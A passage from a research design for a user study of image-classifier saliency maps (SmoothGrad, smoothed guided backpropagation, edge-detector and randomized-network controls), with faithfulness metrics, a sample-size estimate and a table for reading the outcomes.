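| Gradient map | Starting point for SmoothGrad |
| SmoothGrad map | Effect of averaging on a true gradient |
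| GBP map | Starting point for smoothed GBP |
| Smoothed GBP map | The method in question |
| Edge-detector map | Detail from the photograph, with no network involved |
| Smoothed GBP map from a partly randomized network | Learned filters, with the later layers replaced by random weights |

The networks should be convolutional and use ReLUs, so that GBP is well defined. One network should rely on a planted cue, such as a small tag, and another should not, so the researchers know something about the correct map. Both averaged methods should use the same noise level and at least 200 copies. The researchers should show every map next to the photograph, in the same colours and with the same cap on high scores.

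People would first study some pictures with the network's answers and their group's maps. They would then predict the network's answers for new pictures without seeing maps, as in the study by Colin and colleagues. Finally, they would see the network's answers and maps for the new pictures and rate their trust in the map and in the answer separately. Half of the network's answers should be wrong.

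To measure faithfulness, the researchers would compute infidelity and run a removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, once removing the most important pixels first and once the least important. They would report max-sensitivity separately as a measure of stability. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results of removal tests depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted or the true class. The researchers should fix these choices in advance and track the predicted class, because that is the answer people are judging.

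The study would have to be large. Suppose each person makes 21 predictions and accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of about 14 points, including chance variation. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups 80% of the time would then take about 125 people per group, or 875 in all, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Testing whether averaging helps GBP more than it helps the gradient would take twice as many people per group to detect a difference of the same size. The pictures should also come from a large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd ones.

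The main patterns would have these readings:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Averaging GBP raises trust, but not faithfulness or prediction | It improves the map's appearance only |
| Averaging GBP raises faithfulness and prediction as well | The extra trust is at least partly deserved |
| Averaging GBP raises faithfulness but not prediction | The metric misses what users need, or people can't read the map |
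| Averaging GBP raises prediction but not faithfulness | A clearer map helps people for other reasons, or the metrics miss something |
| The edge detector matches smoothed GBP on trust and prediction | The photograph's detail is enough to explain GBP's benefit |
| People trust the partly randomized network's map just as much | Their trust does not depend on how the network chooses its answer |
| Trust rises equally for right and wrong answers | The map makes people more confident without improving calibration |

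A tie between the groups may reflect the task rather than the maps. If no group predicts the network better than the group without maps, the task may be too hard, as it seems to have been for the foxes, or the network's behaviour may be so obvious that people do equally well with any map. The researchers should run a pilot with a map that explicitly marks the planted cue, and change the task if even that map does not help.
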